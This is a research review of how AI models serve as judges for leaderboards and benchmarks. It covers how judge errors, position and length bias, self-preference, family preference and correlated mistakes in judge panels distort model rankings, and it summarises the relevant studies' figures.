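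Pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities, excluding two judges that were heavily influenced by answer order. They agreed less about factual accuracy, at 64.2%, so some disputes were about facts. Low agreement with people can therefore mean that a judge makes mistakes, or that it weights good qualities differently from the people in the study. Fixing the second problem requires deciding whose priorities the leaderboard should reflect.

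### Judging answers and ranking models

A leaderboard needs to rank models in the right order, and an AI judge can do that even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 600 of 1,000 prompts and model B to the other 400.

- **Judge 1** is wrong 30% of the time, at random. On average it gives A 420 of the wins it deserves and 120 it doesn't, for a total of 540. Chance will move this total by about 14 in a typical run, so A almost always comes first.
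- **Judge 2** is wrong only 12% of the time, but all 120 errors favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A gets 480 wins and B gets 520.

Judge 2 is much more accurate than Judge 1 on individual answers, but only Judge 1 gets the ranking right. Adding more prompts would make both rankings more consistent, so it would not correct Judge 2's error.

Random errors do have a cost. If a judge errs at random with probability e, then

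measured win rate − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − 50%)

If a judge picks the wrong winner 30% of the time, a model that should win 60% of comparisons will appear to win 54%, and one that should win 52% will appear to win 50.8%. It would take about 15,000 prompts for that 0.8-point lead to reach statistical significance. Xu, Gaur and colleagues argue in *The Progress Illusion* (2025) that researchers should test judges on models of similar ability, because developers need to compare such models.

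JuStRank shows that both kinds of error occur in practice. Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges, counting each scoring format separately, and compared their rankings with Arena's. The best judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with Arena's. Judges that did better on RewardBench, an established test of judging individual answers, were not always better at ranking models.

Some of the errors were systematic. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B and often placed it first. They underrated one version of GPT-4, which Arena's voters ranked 27th but the judges gave a median rank of 38. Judges with larger biases of this sort tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

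Another systematic error, exaggerating real differences between models, was fairly harmless. When voters preferred one model in about 80% of contests, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, acting as a judge, tended to prefer it in more than 90%. This doesn't change the models' ranking, and may even make it clear with fewer prompts.

Gera and colleagues used different prompts and answers from the ones Arena's visitors had voted on, which may account for some of the disagreement. Han and Kim avoided this problem by giving their judges the same battles as the voters. Before collecting their main results, they predicted that the judges would agree poorly with individual votes but still rank the models well. They expected a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

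Voters clearly preferred one model over the other in 23 pairs. The last column of the table shows how many of these pairs a judge did not reliably rank the same way, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts).

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs never settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
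| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 3 |

The top two judges matched the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts, while on eight pairs it took 50 or more human votes to do the same. A well-matched judge can therefore be less noisy than individual voters. For the other judges, switching to a different judge would probably help more than collecting more verdicts.

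The table doesn't show that Haiku is a better judge than Opus, a larger model from the same company. Opus may give correctness more weight than Arena's voters do, though Han and Kim didn't test this. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its result may be unrepresentative. With only nine models, rankings with a tau of 0.89 and 0.67 differ by the order of just four pairs.

Without human votes, a user might check one judge against another. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. When Han and Kim accepted its conclusions only if Haiku agreed, seven of the remaining eight were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite did not help, because both made the same single mistake.

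### Benchmarks that rank judges

Several benchmarks now rank the judges themselves. They differ mainly in where their ground truth comes from.

JudgeBench checks AI judges against answer keys and code tests. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. But the pairs are especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on GPT-4o's pairs but 45% on pairs of its own answers.

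Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that picked at random each time would be right in both orders for only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o scored 51% with the simple prompt, so Tan and colleagues slightly understate its performance when they describe it as close to random guessing. The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 81%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test with 1,865 prompts. It covers AI judges and also reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to train other models. In most domains the judge must find the one good answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%.

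| Domain | What the judge must do | Source of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spot factual errors | Two AI models that agree, with spot checks |
| Precise instructions | Check rules such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, plus manual checks |
| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | A majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | Tell when a model should refuse | Rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
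| Focus | Find the answer that stays on topic | Deliberately altered prompts that produce off-topic answers |
| Ties | Prefer any correct answer to any wrong one | Questions written and checked by hand |

The factuality labels are the weakest because a judge could score well by making the same mistakes as the two models. The best overall score in the paper was 84.1%, from a small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Both this score and o3-mini's 81% on JudgeBench come from older models, so today's best judges may well do better.

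*RankJudge* (2026) tests AI judges on longer conversations based on reference documents, rather than on single answers. It generates pairs of conversations in which one is clearly worse, checks the pairs automatically, and adds a human audit. Its 21 judges span nearly 1,200 Elo points, and several open-weight models outrank proprietary ones.

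## Which biases do AI judges have, and how are they measured?

Researchers look for biases in an AI judge by changing something unrelated to quality, such as the order of two answers, and seeing whether its verdicts change. This works for most biases, but a judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure because those answers may be better.

### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard test is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it has chosen a different winner each time, so at least one verdict must be wrong.

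If a judge often reverses its verdict when the two answers are swapped, the cause could be position bias or simple indecision. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to distinguish them. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p in either order, the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the answers' content and picks whichever comes first with probability q, the chance is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A reversal rate above 50% therefore points to position bias. One of the judges tested, Google's Gemma 2, reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, the rate expected from a judge that ignores content and picks the first answer 88% of the time.

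Gemma 2 is an old model, and many newer judges do better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-bench and measured how far the share of times each judge picked the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash gave almost the same verdicts when it judged the same items again, so a consistency test alone would have missed its bias.

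A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, it gave conflicting verdicts on 908 comparisons. It picked the summary shown second both times in 794 of these, and the one shown first both times in only one.

The layout of the prompt can reverse a judge's position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever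 summary was next to the article. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it everywhere.

Han and Kim cancelled position bias by asking the judge about each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties. But this doubles the number of judgments and discards any real preference the judge had on the pairs where its verdicts conflicted.

Zarei and colleagues tried to prevent the conflicts instead. Their judges compared summaries on four separate criteria, wrote an analysis before each comparison, and could call two summaries equal. Together, the written analysis and the "equal" option reduced conflicts by 44% to 65%, but much of the gain came from judges declaring more ties. In the case with the most conflicts, GPT-4o-mini's conflict rate fell from 82% to 36%, but the share of comparisons with a consistent winner also fell, from 18% to 9%.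 When judges gave only an overall preference, adding the "equal" option made them less consistent in six of eight settings. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

### Length and style

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content deserves. In the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. Zarei and colleagues then set a word limit for each summary, and a program sent the summary back to its author until its word count was close enough to the limit. After that, the longer summary won 57%. The drop doesn't measure bias alone, because a longer summary can also include more of the important facts.

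Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low because longer answers often contain more useful material, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. The result may depend on how they calculated the correlation.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in medical answers. When judges ranked eight answers to each question, a doubling in length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. The judges had been asked to consider completeness, so longer answers may have deserved some of that rise. The paper also cites a cleaner experiment by another team, in which long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions, where the extra length could not have been useful.

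Style is hard to separate from quality for a similar reason. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o scored answers separately for style, correctness and completeness. A single underlying factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in each score. GPT-4o may have given polished answers too much credit for correctness, or the better models may have been better on all three criteria.

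*ValueBlindBench* (2026) notes that answers can also be written to score well with an AI judge, because judges tend to reward long, confident text that echoes the rubric.

### The layout of the rubric

The order in which a rubric lists its criteria and possible scores can affect an AI judge's marks. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed order and with a balanced mix of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the order at random is an easy remedy, though it doesn't necessarily bring the scores much closer to people's.

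The numbers assigned to rubric levels can also bias a judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers but kept the levels' descriptions, so a judge had to give a different number for the same verdict. Once the scores were converted back, a judge that followed the descriptions should have been as consistent as when it repeated the unchanged task. None of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark became more consistent, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three benchmarks.

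### When a judge prefers its own answer

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers doesn't measure this bias, because those answers may be better. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in only 18.8% of comparisons, but the other judges ranked those answers even lower.

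One way round this problem is to use questions with checkable answers and look only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and a rival's is right. Choosing its own answer is then always an error. But a model that got a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Researchers therefore need to compare how often the judge picks its own wrong answers with how often it picks other models' wrong answers.

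This correction can be large. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty with hard questions. It also cites evidence that stronger models prefer their own answers more, largely because those answers are better. But some bias seems to remain. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), judges favoured answers from their own model family even on fully objective criteria, and passed wrong answers at rates of up to 50%.

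### Eight judges of medical answers

Medical advice rarely has a single correct wording, so Ansari and colleagues used a method that needs no answer key. They compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the ranks other judges gave that same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own judge

Suppose five models, A to E, each answer a question and then rank all five answers, with 1 as the best. A positive result means a model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other models did.

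| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Answer E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | **2** | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge C | 1 | 3 | **2** | 4 | 5 |
| Judge D | 1 | 2 | 4 | **3** | 5 |
| Judge E | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | **3** |
| Average from the others | 1 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank bias | 0 | +0.25 | +1.75 | +1 | +2 |

Judge A ranks its own answer first, but the other judges also rank A's answer first, so A's bias is zero. Judge E has the largest bias because it ranks its own answer third, while all the others rank it last. The average bias across the five judges is +1.

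The example also shows two weaknesses of the measure. First, each judge's score includes a little of the other judges' bias. Judge B ranks its own answer exactly as judges A, D and E do, and gets +0.25 only because judge C moved its own answer ahead of B's. With eight equally biased judges, the other judges' bias would make up about an eighth of the average score. Second, judge A could not have shown any bias, because every other judge already ranked its answer first.

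Ansari and colleagues tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical AI service, then judged all eight models' answers, shown without names and in random order. Each judge scored the answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them by overall clinical judgment. Including further tests with simulated consultations and different instructions, the study collected 13,760 judgments.

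Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
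| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | +0.00 | 18.8% |

The score bias is the same comparison using marks instead of ranks, and it can mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than other judges did, but still ranked them near the top. It probably marked all answers strictly, but its own less so. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

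Opus looks much less biased than Sol in the table partly because it had little room to show bias. The other judges gave Opus's answers an average rank of about 2, so Opus could have raised them by only about one position, and it raised them by 0.97.

Ansari and colleagues checked several possible explanations:

- **The rubric.** When judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, the average bias was 1.26.
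- **Knowing the author.** On 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent self-preference.
- **The subject.** The bias was positive in every medical specialty, and the differences between specialties were no larger than chance would explain.
- **The format.** In 200 simulated consultations with a patient, which the judges saw at four different lengths, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62. It did not clearly change with length.

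The main limitation is that doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A judge that disagrees with the other judges' average may be right, though it is unlikely that all eight judges were right about their own answers and wrong about everyone else's. But each model may write and judge by its own standard for a good medical answer. A leaderboard would still be biased in that case, because its ranking would depend on which model's standard it used.

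The two OpenAI judges had the largest rank bias. This is already a practical concern because OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical benchmarking, according to a review the study cites.

### Answers of equal quality

Another approach is to ask a judge to choose between its own answer and one that is equally good. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every answer out of ten, in steps of a quarter point. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average marks were within 0.25 of each other.

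Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had the model compare pairs of equally good answers by other models and counted how often it picked one designated answer both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models', and three showed no clear bias.

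The medical study may have found bias in only one direction partly because it used different models and tasks, but the methods also hold different things constant. Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. It can't fully do so, because the designated answer in each baseline pair is arbitrary. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes them, it will favour its own answers for their length, and this will register as self-preference. A judge that prefers long answers but writes short ones will seem biased against itself. The medical study avoids this problem by comparing judges on the same answer, so a preference that all of them share cancels out.

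The paired answers may also differ in quality. The two marking models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. When three people grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. The judge chose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) instead of marking each answer separately, and the answer that won on most criteria won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

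Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested other remedies on résumés. They told judges to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined the judge's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These steps cut the preference for a judge's own résumés over human-written ones by 17% to 63%. The reductions may not apply to leaderboards, which compare models with each other rather than with human writers. When judges compared their own résumés with those of other models, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had no consistent preference. Zarei and colleagues also found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries in their study.

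### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues separated a judge's beliefs about authorship from the style of the writing by having ten models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Each model chose 20 sentences from a list of 200 as ingredients for a story, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. The remaining difference was 0.18 points, or about zero without two judges that each put at least 81% of their marks on two neighbouring points of the scale. Each model's choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.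 Yet the judges showed no clear preference for their own choices, so self-preference elsewhere may depend largely on how a text is written.

The researchers then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A "self" label raised the average mark by 0.43 points compared with an "other" label, while the selection's true source had no measurable effect. All ten judges gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own. Compared with no label, six of them raised marks for "self" labels and lowered them for "other" labels.

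In a second test, on research proposals, the "self" label raised overall marks by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility marks by 0.12 points.

The wording of the labels may explain why these results seem to conflict with the medical study, where revealing authorship slightly reduced the bias. Ansari and colleagues showed the models' names, and a model may not identify a name as its own, whereas the phrase "your own" is unambiguous. The obvious remedy is to leave such labels out, but this is difficult in systems where a model reviews and revises its own work.

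### Family preference

A leaderboard that stops models from judging their own answers can still use judges from the same families as the models being ranked. Awuni and colleagues measured how much this matters, using four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). They used one judge from each family, and no judge evaluated its own answers. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments in total.

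To measure whether judges favor their own model family, the researchers compared the support an answer received from its own family's judge with the support it received from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would confuse bias with quality, because a strong family's answers deserve more support.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Family preference | Natural but misleading measure |
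|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |

Qwen's and Yi's judges favour their own families equally, but the misleading measure makes Qwen's look heavily biased and Yi's look fair because Qwen's answers are better. The average preference is 6.7 points. As in the medical study, part of this comes from the other judges favouring their own families, and with only four judges, that part is about a quarter.

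The result held when the researchers controlled for answer length and, on a subset of the answers, for human verdicts. When they repeated the test with smaller judges at full numerical precision, the average was almost the same, but the effects for Qwen and Llama were no longer clear individually. Removing the Qwen judge in the original test reduced the average to 3.7 points.

Familiarity predicted the verdicts, but similarity of style, as measured by a program that compares texts, did not. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and judges assigned about twice the probability per piece to their own family's text as to other families' text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because good answers might be more predictable to a judge for other reasons.

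The medical study found that judges favored their own model family by 1.27 ranks, but that figure includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't show that they favor other models in the family.

As a remedy, Awuni and colleagues recommend a panel in which no competitor's family dominates. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges disagreed more than twice as much across families as within them, so several judges from one family add less variety than the same number from different families.

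### Verdicts that don't follow the rubric

Rubrics tell a judge what to value, which should limit these biases if the judge follows them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges do so on ArenaHard. They asked four judges to mark answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict. They then tried to predict the verdict from the five marks, using a weighted sum and a more flexible formula.

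The marks left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was 71% when the model reasoned before answering and up to 90% when it didn't. The judges also barely distinguished between the criteria. In one of the tests, the rankings of the models were almost identical for most pairs of criteria, with correlations above 0.93.

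Some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following their instructions. The prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject at hand, so a judge could properly weigh the same marks differently for a poem and a program, and a single formula would treat that difference as unexplained. This seems unlikely to account for 90%, though, and readers of such a leaderboard can't tell from the published rubric what decided the results.

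Some rubrics don't determine a winner, no matter how carefully a judge follows them. In an example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one travel plan beats another by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. The rubric allows either set, so the judge has to choose the weights itself. Stating them in advance would prevent this.

Feuer and colleagues also warn that converting verdicts to Elo ratings hides these problems. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the five criteria explained 74% of the variation in individual verdicts but nearly all of the variation in the final ratings. The increase is partly a benefit of averaging, which reduces random errors, but any systematic errors that remain can't be seen in the ratings.

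### Which biases change a ranking?

Self-preference and family preference can change a ranking because they favour particular models. Based on the medical study's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have given its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. If Sol had been the only judge, it would have ranked far higher than fourth. Even with all eight judges, leaving out each judge's ranks for its own answers would swap Sol with Claude Sonnet 5, in fifth place, and leave the other models where they were.

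Length bias has the same effect if some models write longer answers than others, as they usually do. Rubric layout can change a close ranking by making one criterion count for more, but shuffling the order turns most of this bias into random noise. Authorship labels affect the ranking only if the judge sees them.

When each pair of answers appears in both orders, position bias favors no model and mostly adds noise, which makes close contests harder to settle. But a model's results can't be trusted if it always appears first.

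Judges also vary at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed between runs at a setting that allows randomness, and that combining several runs reduced the problem. Repetition doesn't correct bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, nine of twelve judges were consistent enough to need only one run. Yet on three of four sets of essays, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human markers. Each judge erred in its own direction, and another run would have produced nearly the same wrong mark.

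## When is it circular to evaluate AI with AI?

If language models have similar faults, using one to evaluate another can seem circular. But an evaluation is only truly circular if nothing outside the models could show that its verdict is wrong. In practice, people use the word for four different problems:

- The judge helped to train or produce what it judges.
- The judge makes the same mistakes as the model.
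- The judge is weaker than the model at the task.
- The only evidence that the judge is accurate comes from other AI judges.

These problems need different remedies. Switching to another company's judge, for example, may avoid a conflict over training data, but it won't help if every company's models make the same mistakes.

### Judges that helped to train the model

Developers often train a new model partly on text written by an existing one. If the existing model later judges the new one, it is grading a model trained on its own output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) calls the resulting bias "preference leakage" and defines three relationships that can cause it: the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, one is derived from the other, or both belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured models trained on text that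 they or a related model had written.

This bias differs from self-preference because the judge didn't write the answers, and the student model may come from another company. Suppose a startup trains its model on answers from GPT, and a leaderboard then uses GPT as its judge. A rule against judging models from one's own company wouldn't exclude GPT. *Preference Leakage* describes the bias as harder to detect than previously known biases. This is presumably partly because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

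As with self-preference, a high mark alone doesn't prove bias, so researchers need to compare it with unrelated judges' marks for the same answers.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

A judge can get a ranking wrong even if it doesn't prefer any model's style. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 84. The judge accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It shares more mistakes with A than with B.

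| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 84 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 12 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Score reported by the judge | 92 | 88 |

The judge ranks A first, although B is better. It still gets 184 of its 200 verdicts right, or 92%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that shared mistakes can completely reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might grade models C and D on 100 yes-or-no questions, using its own answers as the key, when only 70 of those answers are correct. Both models also get those 70 questions right. Of the other 30, C gets 10 right and D gets 20, so their true scores are 80 and 90. But on those 30 questions the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives C 90 and D 80.

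The reversal is certain only if each question has two possible answers and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which were 79% correct, to rank ten leading models on MMLU, the order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

The same paper shows why high agreement with the ground truth is weak protection against a wrong ranking. If a judge is right about 92% of a model's answers, its errors on the other 8% could all go in the same direction, making the score eight points too high or too low. So 92% agreement on each of two models guarantees the right order only if the models are more than 16 points apart. For models two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%. These are worst cases, and a judge whose errors affect all models equally would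 do much better.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Adding more judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. If every pair of judges in a panel of n has the same correlation, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges, in the sense that its average verdict has the same amount of random error. With nine judges and r = 0.5, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8. However many judges join, the total can't exceed 1/r.

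| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families on three datasets in which 100 people had labeled each item. Kohli treated the majority's choice as correct. On two of the datasets, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the third, they had to pick the more plausible of two hypotheses. The average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, r was 0.44 and the panel was worth 2.0.

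On the dataset where the panel did worst, its majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one method that helped on some data and hurt on other data. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests, but this is of limited practical use because finding that judge requires the ground truth that the panel was meant to replace.

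Some items are hard for everyone, which would produce a correlation even between judges with nothing else in common. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. On the worst dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the accuracy gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. The true share could be higher, since some items may be easy for people but hard for language models.

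Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On the same dataset, the correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Mixed panels are still worthwhile because they can offset each family's preference for its own answers, but they can't be relied on to catch factual mistakes. Asking the judges to reason before answering didn't help either, as it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

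Other research suggests that shared mistakes are widespread. Kohli cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models, which found that the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

A much larger panel did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on samples from the same three datasets and found that together they were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of 0.43 to 0.49. A different panel of 32 models, asked to identify toxic comments, was worth 1.7 votes.

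Li and colleagues also show that a panel's usefulness depends on its purpose. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a researcher may want to reproduce that split instead of finding the most popular label. The 32 judges reproduced such splits as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset.

Choosing a panel's judges carefully can help a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. The new judges were less accurate, but their mistakes overlapped less with the other judges' mistakes. The researchers picked and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

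### A judge that can't keep up

*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 math olympiad problems. A mathematician reviewed them all, edited 647, and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for marking against a short answer. Five leading models then attempted the remaining 4,181.

Two AI judges, Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compared the models' answers with the answer key. Omni-Judge is a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained for the job.

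| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was faulty. Excluding those, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it couldn't determine whether two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected a correct answer because the fraction was written differently in the answer key.

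GPT-5's total hardly changed, even though the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers. The disagreements must have gone in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Gemini 3 Pro's total changed more, but a user who saw only GPT-5's two totals would have had no reason to suspect Omni-Judge.

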